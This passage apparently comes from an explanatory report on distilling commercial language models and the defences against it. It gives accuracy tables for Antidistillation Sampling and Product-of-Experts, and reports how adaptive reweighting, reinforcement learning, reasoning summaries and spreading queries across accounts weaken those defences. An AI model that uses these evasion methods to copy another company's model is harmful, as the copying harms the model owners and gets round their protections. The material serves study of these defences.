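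up to a constant. If the two sides agree about what is valuable and $\eta = \lambda$, the defence cancels out. In practice they use different models to estimate the value, and the attacker can only reweight responses that the company actually returned.

The table shows how much this helped. The third defence in each group, Product-of-Experts, blends the target's token probabilities with those of a small model, so it suppresses text the small model wouldn't have generated.

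| Test and defence | Target's accuracy | Copy, all traces weighted equally | Copy, useful traces weighted more | Time to write responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1.0 times |
| GSM8K, Antidistillation Sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9 times |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6 times |
| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1.0 times |
| MATH, Antidistillation Sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9 times |
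| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3 times |

On GSM8K, Antidistillation Sampling seemed to lower the score of the attacker's copy by 23 points. Against the adaptive attacker, it lowered the copy's score by 5.2 points and the score of the company's own service by 5.1. The trade-off was slightly better for the company on MATH, a set of harder problems, but the differences there are close to the variation between runs.

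Training the copy further with reinforcement learning weakens the defence even more. Javaheri and colleagues distilled a small model from traces defended at three strengths, which lowered the target's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. After reinforcement learning, copies made at the first two strengths performed almost as well as a copy trained on clean traces. They also beat a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the defended traces still helped. Only the third strength did lasting damage to the copy, but it left the target too inaccurate for customers to want.

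### Is there a labels-only baseline for text?

A classifier's customers need its top labels, and those labels are enough to train a good copy. Whether the same is true of a language model depends on what the customer is buying.

If customers want only a final answer, such as a number, the company can hide the reasoning. A copy learns much less from a bare answer than from the label "dog". In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) found that removing the reasoning reduced a copy's accuracy on mathematics from 67.8% to 31.4%. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, a small model reached 3.4% when trained only on GSM8K questions and answers, and 52% to 55% when trained on the fuller responses of three commercial models. Some of that gap may come from learning how to set out a solution, since the model scored under 1% before training.

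Other customers want the text itself. A program written for a customer is also an example from which an attacker's model can learn to write code, and Jiang found that removing the reasoning did nothing to protect code generation. Javaheri and colleagues make the same point about proofs, where leaving out steps would hinder an attacker but also a researcher who needs the proof.

Many companies hide a model's full reasoning and return a summary with the final answer. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether these summaries can still be used to train a copy. They trained one copy on full traces and another on approximate reasoning that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries and answers. The second copy was worse at first, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap on the two harder tests. On GSM8K, the copy made from summaries sometimes lost more of its earlier ability.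 They found the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, and reported their results to the companies concerned.

Text therefore has a looser version of the labels-only baseline, in which an attacker can probably train on any response that explains a solution well enough for a customer to follow. Nobody has proved this, and the evidence comes mostly from mathematics tasks and from copies with a few billion weights or fewer. A company can still protect whatever its customers don't need to see. It can also refuse to answer questions on a whole subject, which makes text less exposed than a classifier's labels in that respect. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions stopped one attempt to distil its cybersecurity ability, though honest security researchers lose the answers too.

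The same limits hold in full when the language model is used as a grader. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric to guide its own model's reinforcement learning. The score is a label, so corrupting or hiding the reasoning behind it wouldn't make it less useful.

The three agencies recommend a more selective approach, in which companies "subtly alter responses" only for suspected distillers. This resembles Adaptive Misinformation, except that the company judges an account's behaviour instead of a single query. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few abilities. A thief who sends ordinary pictures to a photograph classifier gives its owner less evidence than that. However, Javaheri and colleagues think such detection currently works mostly in hindsight, because attackers spread their queries over many accounts. The agencies also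 report that distillers already check the quality of responses to detect countermeasures, and switch automatically to another route when a company blocks them. An attacker who notices an altered answer can discard it and ask again from a different account.
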